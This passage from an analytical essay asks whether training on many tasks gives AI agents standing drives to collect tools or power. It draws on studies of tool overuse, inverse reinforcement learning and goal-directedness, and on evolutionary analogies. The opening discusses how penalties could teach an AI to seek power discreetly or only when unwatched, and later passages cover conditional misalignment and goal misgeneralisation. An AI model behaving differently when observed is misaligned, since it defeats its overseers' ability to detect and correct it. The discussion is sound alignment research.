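Penalties also work only when someone notices the behaviour. Ngo and colleagues warn that negative feedback on power-seeking could end up rewarding an AI for seeking power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely. If the developer in the example with a 3-point penalty catches only a third of the needless collecting, the average penalty falls to 1 point, and always collecting again beats the conditional strategy. An agent that could tell when the developer was watching might learn to check for that instead of whether it needed the tools.

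### What the agent can tell about the task

Clear instructions lower k, because an agent told "you won't need tools" doesn't have to work this out for itself. A more capable model probably has a lower k too, because it can predict what a tool will do more accurately and with less computation. But a lower k won't make standing drives fade as models improve if c is close to zero, because an agent that loses nothing by collecting has no reason to check, however easy checking is.

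Something like this may explain why the six language models in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) called tools they didn't need. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Yet a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activity before it wrote its first word, could predict whether the model would fail a task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

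Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls, but often the ones they needed. In one model, each skipped call lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. When Sun and colleagues used the classifier's verdict to start each answer with a sentence for or against using a tool, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. So the information was available and easy to read, but the models made little use of it.

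This casts doubt on part of Zeng and colleagues' explanation for tool overuse. They found that models called tools just as often on problems they could reliably solve alone, and inferred that the models underestimate their knowledge. But a model that had accurate information about its abilities and called tools out of habit would produce the same pattern.

Information about the task can also affect what training changes. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both traits and shows them on unrelated questions. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without the instruction, though still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising,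 so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. By analogy, workshop tasks that openly asked for tools might teach the agent to fetch them on request, with less effect on what it does otherwise.

The behaviour can then depend on the wrong condition. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined this method and two others as remedies for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. With all three remedies, a model could look safe under ordinary questions but still behave badly in contexts that resembled the original training. Similarly, an agent could fetch tools whenever a message looks like one of its old instructions, without checking whether the tools are useful.

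### From a habit to an end

"Always collect" describes what the agent does in training, which could be a habit or a drive. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovations. When he notices his mistake, he turns towards an open door rather than trying to get through the old one, because his goal was to get into the building and using the old door was a habit.

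Tools are an end for the workshop agent if it finds new ways to get them when the usual way fails, and if it will give up other things for them, such as points on its current task. Continuing to fetch tools after they have stopped being useful could come from either a habit or a drive, although psychologists treat that kind of persistence as the mark of a habit.

If the tools always lie in the same place, training does not favour a drive over a habit. Now suppose the developer moves them around and hides them in different containers, so that a habit secures them on only half the tasks. With q = 0.9 and the original costs, an agent with the habit earns 4.0, while one that finds the tools wherever they are earns 8.0. Training would then favour an agent that treats having the tools as a target.

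But tools that are hard to reach also take more effort to collect, which raises c. If c rises to 3, always collecting and collecting when useful both earn 6.0, and any further rise favours the agent that checks. An agent that can plan its way to hidden tools can probably also predict whether they will help, which lowers k. So the conditions that turn a habit into an end tend to favour a conditional strategy over both. A standing drive is most likely for something that nearly every task needs and that the agent can get in many ways with little effort. For an AI that works on a computer, access permissions might be an example.

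### Stored values and subgoals

Research on people and animals suggests how habit and planning could combine into something like a drive. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* contrasts model-free control, which relies on learned value estimates, with model-based control, which plans from knowledge of causes. Learned estimates take little computation to use, but after a change they stay wrong until the agent has experienced the consequences. Planning takes more computation but adapts quickly. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* points out that stored values are worth relying on when the long-run value of an action changes slowly. Money, unlike a rope, is likely to keep its value from one task to the next.

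An agent that stores a value for the action of grabbing an axe forms a habit, but one that stores a value for having an axe can search for ways to get one. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans (2015)* concerns an arrangement of this kind, in which habit selects the goal. If the agent then planned how to reach that goal, it would open an unfamiliar cupboard to get an axe without considering whether the axe was useful.

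*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) defends the opposite arrangement, in which a goal-directed process chooses among habitual sequences of actions. An agent built this way would first decide whether the task called for an axe, then rely on habit only for the movements to fetch it. The same two abilities can therefore produce either a drive or a conditional strategy, depending on which one chooses the goal.

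Subgoals could acquire values in a similar way. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* cites brain-imaging studies that found prediction errors (signals that something went better or worse than expected) for subgoals as well as final goals. If an AI learned like this, getting tools could reinforce the behaviour that led to them, even on a task where the tools were useless. But these studies were of people, and a developer need not give an AI separate signals for subgoals.

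Stored values can also influence a decision without determining it. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* considers a smoker who has decided to quit but reaches for a cigarette on seeing the packet. It models an action's overall value as a weighted average of its habitual value and its planned value. Suppose the workshop agent has a stored value of 4 points for having an axe, left over from tasks where it helped, while its planner correctly puts the value of fetching one for the walk to the flag at −1. With a weight of 0.3 on the stored value and 0.7 on the planned value, the total is 0.5, so the agent fetches the axe. Having an axe is then a real end for the agent, but one it would pursue only if the planned loss were less than about 1.7 points.

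An override can hide such a tendency. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained an agent made of two networks. One proposed a default action, the other could replace it, and training maximised:

reward − λ × (complexity of the default + departure from the default)

A cue indicated which of two destinations the agent had to walk to, and it indicated one more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue. With both networks running, the agent still went to the right place, but when Moskovitz and colleagues disabled the second network, the agent always went to the more common destination. So an agent that collects tools only when they are useful could still have "always collect" as its default.

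### What each view assumes about q, c and k

People who expect shared training to instil shared goals assume that q is close to 1 for resources and that c is small. They also need k to be more than negligible, so the claim that unrestricted goals are simpler to represent is important to their argument. These values may well hold for money in commercial tasks, but probably not for axes in a varied workshop.

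Soares's argument is more about persistence than tools. On hard problems, trying again is nearly always worthwhile, so q is close to 1. It may be hard to tell a hopeless obstacle from a difficult one, which would make k high. Training that often interrupts the agent and deducts points for carrying on would raise c. We can infer little from these values about whether the agent will want resources.

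The third view requires k to be close to zero, because the agent receives its goal as an input. It also requires many tasks on which collecting is useless or harmful. The four-room experiment by Barreto and colleagues included such tasks, since each class of object was as likely to subtract points as to add them.

Shard theorists assume that q varies with the surroundings, and that an easily checked cue such as timber is a good enough guide to when tools help. Thorstad and Gallow point out that the model leaves out some of what an agent may have to sacrifice for more resources. In training, the agent loses only c points, but at work it might have to give up time or harm people it cares about. A tendency that training favoured when collecting meant losing one point may be too weak to make the agent collect when it would lose much more.

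Developers can estimate q by running each task with and without the tool, and they can change c through the reward. Nobody has a comparable way to measure k. The classifier Sun and colleagues trained shows that a model has the information it needs, but not how much training the model would need to act on it.

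## Whether behaviour can show what an agent wants

A developer who knew q, c and k could still only forecast what training favours. To find out whether a particular agent has a standing drive, the developer has to examine the agent, and the obvious way to start is to watch what it does. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to turn this watching into a calculation. It works back from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour.

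Too many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and treats the useless ones among them as a key difficulty. Martin's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some simple cases. A reward that is the same everywhere explains any behaviour, since nothing the agent does can change it. Multiplying every reward by five doesn't change which behaviour is best.

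Another case, called shaping, matters more for drives. Suppose one reward function gives the workshop agent 10 points for mending the fence. A second does the same, but also adds 4 points whenever the agent picks up an axe and takes 4 away whenever it puts one down or ends the attempt still holding one. Every complete attempt earns the same total under both, so they favour exactly the same behaviour, even though the second gives points for picking up axes.

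More data would not remove this kind of ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well, so the reward is only partially identifiable. They also analyse how much this matters for different uses. Someone who only wants to train a second agent to mend fences can use either of the two reward functions above.

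An observer who can choose the tasks can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose one reward gives 10 for finishing the task, and another gives 10 for finishing plus 1 for holding an axe. Both explain an agent that fetches axes whenever they help, but only the second could explain a detour to the cupboard for an axe on the walk to the flag. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which reports the key-collecting experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, traces goal misgeneralization to the same ambiguity. If two rewards favour the same behaviour throughout training, the agent may learn to act on either, and the difference appears only when the situation changes.

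Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour can reveal more about what an agent wants if its training rewards it for keeping its choices somewhat random. How often such an agent picks each action gives information about how much better one action is than another, but an agent that always takes the best action doesn't reveal this.

### One equation with two unknowns

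Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They were thinking of AI systems that try to learn the preferences of people, who make systematic mistakes, but their argument applies to any policy.

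They describe an agent as a pair. One part is a reward function, R. The other is a planner, p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, and which contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. The agent's behaviour, π, is the result of applying one to the other:

p(R) = π

Even an observer who knows π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, has one equation with two unknowns, the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π.

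For example, a workshop agent might carry a rope when it has to cross a ditch and leave it behind when it walks to the flag. Leaving the rope always earns a reward of 0, and the table shows the reward for taking it.

| Planner and reward | Taking the rope to the ditch | Taking the rope to the flag | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, reward R | 5 | −1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
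| Anti-rational planner, reward −R | −5 | 1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Fixed rule, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Takes the rope to ditches and leaves it otherwise |

Three agents can behave identically, taking a rope to a ditch and leaving it behind on the way to a flag, even though only the first wants to cross the ditch. The second wants to avoid crossing but always picks the worst action for doing so, and the third wants nothing and follows a rule. Testing them at a river would not distinguish them. If the first took the rope there, the second would too if it had a negative reward for taking it, and so would the third if its rule also covered rivers.

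Relying on behaviour alone would be a serious problem for a helper trying to serve an agent's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem which implies that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The ambiguity is less serious for someone who only wants to predict the agent, because all three pairs imply the same behaviour. Much of the question about standing drives is about how an agent would behave in situations nobody has yet observed, and we can answer that part by observing it in new situations.

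The reason for the behaviour is harder to determine. Suppose the agent fetches an axe on its way to the flag. It may want axes and plan well, or it may want only to reach the flag and plan badly, perhaps because it relies on an old estimate that axes are worth 4 points. Showing it that axes are useless would show which explanation is right if the bad planner learns from evidence. But a bad planner could have an error that no evidence corrects, and it would then keep fetching axes just as an agent that wanted them would. Whether the behaviour counts as a drive or a mistake then depends on assumptions about what good planning is.

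### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

An agent that keeps crossing ditches might want to cross them, or it might hate crossing them and keep doing so by mistake. The second explanation seems implausible, but choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner (how the agent chooses actions) and a reward function (what it wants), and found that this measure doesn't pick out the sensible pair.

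Suppose the simplest pair that fits the agent's behaviour takes a program a million characters long. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so a slightly longer program can produce the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into the fixed rule with zero reward, which is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. The same is true of a pair whose reward function gives 1 point for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other. The anti-rational pair needs only two extra minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward.

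Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account of a person is more complex than these, because it has to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to include such details. People from different cultures, or the same person on different occasions, also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their claim about complexity a conjecture and admit that their arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

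The conjecture is less convincing for some artificial agents. A chess program that searches well for checkmate has a short, sensible description as a search procedure plus a goal, and this may be about as short as any description of its play. The sensible pair and the strange ones would then be about equally simple. Simplicity still couldn't single out the sensible pair, because the anti-rational pair always fits the program's play too.

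Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the fixed rule among the simplest pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out pairs that put all the complexity in one half, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other strange pairs, with the complexity spread across both halves, to pass. One could also design a programming language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but the designer would already need to know which pair is sensible.

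Assumptions that don't come from the behaviour would help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. A developer might assume that if the workshop agent uses a rope well at ditches, it understands ropes elsewhere too, and that it corrects its mistakes when it sees good evidence. Under those assumptions, repeated trips to fetch a useless axe are evidence of a drive or a habit.

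### Treating a system as if it had goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to explain a system by its goals. An observer who takes what he called the physical stance predicts a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance predicts a system by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, as Dennett is quoted in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). On this view, an observer may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict it.

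Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but they would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path more easily. Dennett considered a thermostat the simplest artefact that the intentional stance fits. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They also discuss the network in the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its numerical weights.

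A common objection is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. If an agent twitches at random, a utility function that gives a high number to exactly that series of twitches makes the agent a perfect maximiser. The reward function above that gives 1 point for whatever the policy does works the same way. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, say that any measure of goal-directedness has to rule this out. They suggest either excluding goals about the system's own actions or penalising complicated utility functions. The measures that follow all restrict the possible goals, and each can miss a goal outside its limits.

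### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and not a device, which reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule. They consider a large collection of devices and a collection of agents with different goals, and ask how probable the observed behaviour would be under each. If A is the average probability under the agents and D the average under the devices, and both collections start out equally likely, then:

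probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

One test compared two explanations for the path of a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a device, which chooses each move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it, or an agent, which heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The device explanation allowed more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation fit its path about 940 times better. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation fit far better. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because even a poor route to a hard target is difficult to explain by simple reactions.

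An agent is harder to recognise when its goal changes. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Their calculation classed the triangle as an agent only when they allowed agents to switch goals along the way, and otherwise a device was the better explanation.

Langosco and colleagues used the method to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in a new situation but its behaviour still looks more like an agent's than a device's. In a small grid where any open square could be the goal, they compared a policy that always found the goal, one that went to the goal's old position, and one that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The first two each had a 0.9999 probability of being agents, and the third had a probability of 0.0674.

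The probability separates competent behaviour from incompetent behaviour, but it is the same for the right goal and the wrong one. To tell which goal an agent has, an observer must compare the individual goals in the collection. This could in principle distinguish a standing drive from a conditional strategy, if the collection included both "finish the task" and "hold the tools" and the observations included tasks where tools don't help. On the eighty tasks where they do help, an agent that fetches the tools and then mends the fence could be pursuing one goal throughout or could have switched from one to another. Langosco and colleagues add that choosing a sensible collection of goals with sensible starting probabilities is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

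### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better an observer could predict an agent's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness. The observer first turns the goal into a family of predictions, which run from an agent that always takes the best action for the goal, through one that acts at random, to one that always takes the worst. The observer then uses the prediction that fits best. For an agent that makes one choice at a time, the score is:

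average log of the probability predicted for the chosen action − log (1 / number of actions)

If a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, as the anti-rational planner does. MacDermott and colleagues note that the measure could easily be changed to give such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the simpler version.

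Researchers can also calculate the score without naming a goal in advance, by searching for the goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour, but this search can find a goal narrower than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid with a cliff, giving an optimal agent a target area of one, two, three or four squares. With the larger areas, the score for the true goal dropped from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because the goal was easier to achieve and so doing well was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest squares in the area, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than its true goal did.

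MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about means and ends. Suppose an agent's choices affect the fence only by determining whether it has an axe, so that anyone who knows whether it has one learns nothing more about the fence from its choices. Then the agent's score for axes must be at least as high as its score for the fence. The proof assigns each axe outcome the expected value of the fence outcomes that follow from it. This turns any preference about fences into a preference about axes that predicts the agent's choices equally well. They call instrumental goals of this kind pseudo-terminal goals because they look just like final ones.

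The theorem doesn't apply when an agent wants the means on some tasks and not on others, so the score can help there. Suppose the workshop agent makes one choice per task, to fetch an axe or leave it. An agent with a standing drive fetches the axe every time and scores 0.69 for goals that concern only axes. A planner that fetches it on the eighty tasks where it helps and leaves it on the other twenty scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. If the observer lets the goal depend on the task as well, the planner also scores 0.69, because "have an axe when the task needs one" predicts its choices perfectly. A higher score when the goal can depend on the task is therefore a sign of a conditional strategy.

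If the planner also fetches the axe on the twenty tasks where it makes no difference, the gap disappears. An agent with a habit of grabbing axes would also score just as high as one with a drive, as long as the axes stayed in their usual place. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes only the situations in which the observer watched the agent. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if a single different step at the start takes them to different places. The score also depends on the choice of variables. The researchers point out that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little, because that text is its action.

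### Using the abilities a system has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, start with the goal already fixed, since they state it in the prompt. They ask how far a model uses the abilities it has to achieve that goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it failed at the task, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated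 towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm over chance out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, all since overtaken by newer ones. Most did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Urging one model to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

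The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But it measures effort towards an assigned goal, and Everitt and colleagues say they did not assess any goals the models might have of their own. A model with a standing drive to collect tools would lose points only when collecting them made its tower worse, so it could get a perfect score if that never happened. If it did lose points, the score wouldn't show whether the drive was the cause, because training to keep answers short could produce the same loss.

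### What to add to observation

Changing an agent's surroundings and seeing whether its behaviour changes too can reveal more about its goals than watching it on its usual tasks. One such test is to swap the workshop agent's crowbar for a rubber one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals should still predict behaviour after such changes, while spurious ones predict it only in familiar conditions. They leave this idea to later work, but mention that Kenton and colleagues had already built it into their definition of an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when the way its surroundings work changes.

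An agent may also fail such a test because it lacks the skill to pass. To account for this, the study in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the agent's abilities first, then altered its surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally hard, and with goals that were only steps towards another goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected what it did. An observer who saw only its detours towards those cues could easily mistake them for signs that the agent wanted to reach the cues.

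The experimenters also used probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, like the one Sun and colleagues trained. They looked for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned about what to do. Finding such information does not show that the agent acts on it, and the models that Sun and colleagues studied made little use of the information inside them.

Evidence about how an agent makes decisions can separate explanations that fit the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to stay in the hand. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. These goals correspond to different programs, which are easy to tell apart. If her program estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates them from how confidently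 Bob is playing and stays in when they are below one half, she wants Bob to win.

They add that this works only if the quantities in the program mean what their names suggest. The quantities in a trained network have no names. A developer might find a number inside the workshop agent that rises whenever the agent holds an axe, but that number could represent whether the agent has an axe, how useful the axe will be on this task, or how much the agent wants one. All three would look the same on a fence-mending task.

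## What evolution produced: general cognition and specific drives

We can't tell from behaviour alone what a trained agent wants, so both sides of the dispute also argue by analogy with evolution. An animal had to find food, escape predators, win a mate and raise its young, and its genes became more common only if it did well enough overall to leave descendants. Biologists call this overall success fitness, and it resembles the single reward that an AI earns across many tasks. If training on many tasks tends to instil goals common to those tasks, we might expect animals to want resources in general.

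### How general animal cognition is

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, contrast two accounts of what selection produced. On the modular account, which they draw largely from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, any problem that recurs for long enough gets its own inherited solution. For instance, a digging wasp measures a hole before putting a larva and some prey into it. If interrupted at any point, it starts the whole sequence again. Such solutions are fast and reliable, and selection can change one without disturbing the rest. General reasoning needs brain tissue that uses a lot of energy, and it less reliably produces useful behaviour.

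Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1992 that general learning would also lack a standard of success. A good rule for choosing food is a bad rule for choosing a mate, and no animal can see how a choice will affect its number of grandchildren. Their argument supports specialised motives better than specialised reasoning. An animal can use the same sense of direction to reach water or a mate, but it needs a different standard to judge each.

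The evidence for general cognition comes mostly from test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called g, typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. Burkart and colleagues find that recent studies are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates too. They add that researchers still have to check, especially in primates, whether the factor reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour.

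Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that g is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, so it can't explain how a mind works or how it evolved. Burkart and colleagues themselves mention a model in which g appears without any general mechanism, because abilities that start out separate strengthen one another as a child develops. Motivation could produce a similar pattern, since the hungriest rat may do well on every test if all of them are rewarded with food.

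Burkart and colleagues conclude that some skills develop automatically with fixed content, while others look just as specialised but are learned, often with help from other animals. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further for humans, arguing that children learn even skills like imitation and understanding other minds from the people around them, much as they learn to read. In her account, genes contribute a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general learning. Reading is a convincing model because writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced an ability to read, but her claim about imitation is more controversial. If she is right, people inherit some of the motives that help them learn, but acquire many of their distinctively human skills from others.

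Evolution therefore probably produced at least some cognition that serves many purposes. But a high score across many tests doesn't show that an animal wants anything beyond what each test offers.

### Hoarding food

Hoarding is the most literal kind of resource-seeking in animals. Squirrels, jays, chickadees and hamsters store food, some in a single larder and others in many small hiding places. A species that scatters its food has to find it again, and Burkart and colleagues note that selection may give such a species a very good spatial memory without making it cleverer in other ways.

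The triggers are fairly specific. Chickadees store more food as the days shorten, and hamsters carry more home after going without food. A hand-reared squirrel that has never experienced winter will still try to bury a nut, and may go through the digging and covering movements on a bare floor. It can't be planning for a winter it knows nothing about. The wasted movements look like a habit, but the squirrel inherited them rather than learned them.

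Animals that hoard seldom hoard resources in general. Squirrels also collect nesting material, but they do so to build a nest, not because nuts are plentiful. Packrats are a partial exception. They gather bones, sticks and bits of metal as well as food, though much of this ends up in or around the nest. Hoarding is therefore closer to the context-bound motives of shard theory than to a standing drive to collect whatever might be useful.

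A general drive would have had little to aim at. Food rots, most animals can't carry water, and a surplus of one thing rarely makes up for a shortage of another. No wild animal has had anything it could exchange for whatever it lacked.

### Money as a means and as an end

Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, ask why money motivates people so strongly. They rule out an instinct for money itself, because money is only about 3,000 years old and people from societies without it soon learn to use it when they move to one that has it. Their Tool Theory is that people want money only for what it buys, which makes it a purely instrumental goal. Their Drug Theory is that money also acts on motives that evolved for other things, as saccharin tastes sweet without supplying any sugar, so that money is at least partly an end in itself.

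In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport introduced the term "functional autonomy" for a motive that begins as a means of serving another and then persists on its own, so that the two are connected only historically. Lea and Webley consider money a good example, and class Allport's idea as a kind of Drug Theory. They also quote the sociologist Georg Simmel on the miser, for whom all other goods lead to money and not the other way round.

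Lea and Webley think that Tool Theory is inadequate by itself, but much of their evidence doesn't show that people want money for its own sake. In one study, children overestimated the size of coins compared with similar objects. In another, after a decade of rapid inflation, people remembered old British coins as larger than identical coins with new decimal names. The old coins had once bought more, so the memory could reflect how useful they used to be. People also respond to the face value of money when prices have changed, which economists call money illusion. This may happen because people who care only about what money can buy miscalculate how much it can buy.

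Social rules about gifts are also hard to interpret. Young adults in Britain told researchers that money wasn't a suitable present for their mothers, although cash would let a mother choose what she wanted. This shows that money means more to people than its purchasing power. But these young adults were avoiding money, so their answers are poor evidence that people desire it for its own sake.

Lea and Webley also cite a brain-imaging experiment in which the prospect of immediate money activated areas associated with immediate reward, even though the money was a token for an online bookshop and nothing bought with it would arrive for days. They take this as evidence against Tool Theory. But an agent that learns values would respond the same way to something useful only as a means, as the workshop agent did to an axe.

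A collapsing currency offers a better test, because it loses most of its uses. People quickly lose interest in a currency that becomes worthless, as Tool Theory predicts. During decades of high inflation in parts of Latin America and Africa, people stopped wanting their local currency but still wanted dollars. Lea and Webley count this partly in favour of Drug Theory, although dollars could still buy things. The few people who cling to obsolete coins are better evidence for Drug Theory, but the reports about them are mostly anecdotes. Misers are the most persuasive case, because they hoard more than they need for savings or investment. However, clinical research gives some support for a link between hoarding money and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so misers may not show much about how most people come to want money.

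Even if Drug Theory is correct, the underlying motives may be specific. Lea and Webley suggest an instinct to trade, which could have grown out of exchanging favours with non-relatives, and an instinct to play with small objects. They call this the most speculative part of their argument. In a published reply, George Ainslie wrote that neither instinct would explain why coins look larger than they are. He thought money could become emotionally rewarding simply because it is hard to get and more useful than other prizes. He expected a currency to lose this appeal some time after it stopped being useful. On his account, the attraction to money is therefore more like an out-of-date value estimate than a permanent drive.

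### Curiosity as a shared means

Knowledge is a stronger example of a means that became an end. Information about the surroundings helps an animal find food, escape danger and choose a place to live. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews how psychologists came to accept that animals also seek information for its own sake.

Curiosity did not fit Clark Hull's influential theory that all motives were either bodily needs or things an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. Harry Harlow's monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours with no reward beyond the puzzles themselves. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored new places when they could have been eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere unfamiliar. Babies explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food.

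The two kinds of motive also differ in how long they last. An animal may learn to work for a sound that predicts food, but it will stop unless the sound is often paired with food again. The chance to explore stays rewarding without any such pairing. This is a problem for Allport's view, because it suggests that learning within a lifetime doesn't usually turn a means into a lasting end. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the motive to explore.

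With curiosity, natural selection turned something useful for many purposes into a general motive. Curiosity is the best natural precedent for the claim that training on many tasks gives an AI general goals, although it is a drive for knowledge and experience, not for possessions or power.

### What the analogy with evolution can support

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a wider range of desires. Prehistoric people who pursued hot meals, sharper axes, popular friends and attractive mates had more descendants. Evolution gave people separate desires for these things, though in principle it could have given them a single desire for descendants and left them to pursue everything else as a means. The separate desires served fitness well enough until people became clever enough to satisfy them without having more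 descendants, with birth control as the standard example.

This reading supports part of the first view, because things that were only means to fitness became ends. But the desires on the list are separate and fairly specific. The axe also seems different from the meal, because an inherited circuit can respond to sweetness or a full stomach, but it is hard to see how genes could build one that responds specifically to axes.

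Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope have both made similar objections. Byrnes thinks that large parts of the human brain, including those that hold concepts such as "axe" and "money", start out empty and fill up through learning. Genes can't attach a desire directly to a concept that the brain hasn't learned yet. They can build simpler circuits that produce rewards and a way of learning from those rewards, and a desire for axes has to develop from these during life. Byrnes therefore compares the genome to the code that an AI developer writes, and a person's lifetime to the training run.

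Pope adds that modern people learned their values in the modern environment they grew up in. They are not prehistoric people whose values went wrong in a new one. Someone who loves ice cream, for example, learned to love it by eating it. Pope therefore thinks learning within a lifetime is a better guide to AI training than evolution is. Such learning changes behaviour directly and keeps correcting it, while selection acts only on genes, and only through which animals reproduce.

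These objections weaken the simple inference that because evolution produced drives, training a network will too. An AI, like a person, might still learn lasting desires from its rewards, but the research on money shows that human learning is mixed evidence for this.

Evolution and AI training differ in other ways that affect whether means shared by many tasks become goals in themselves. No prehistoric human had a concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have produced people who pursued it deliberately. A language model that has read about fences already has a concept of a mended fence, and training can attach a goal to that concept directly. This makes substitutes such as a love of axes less necessary.

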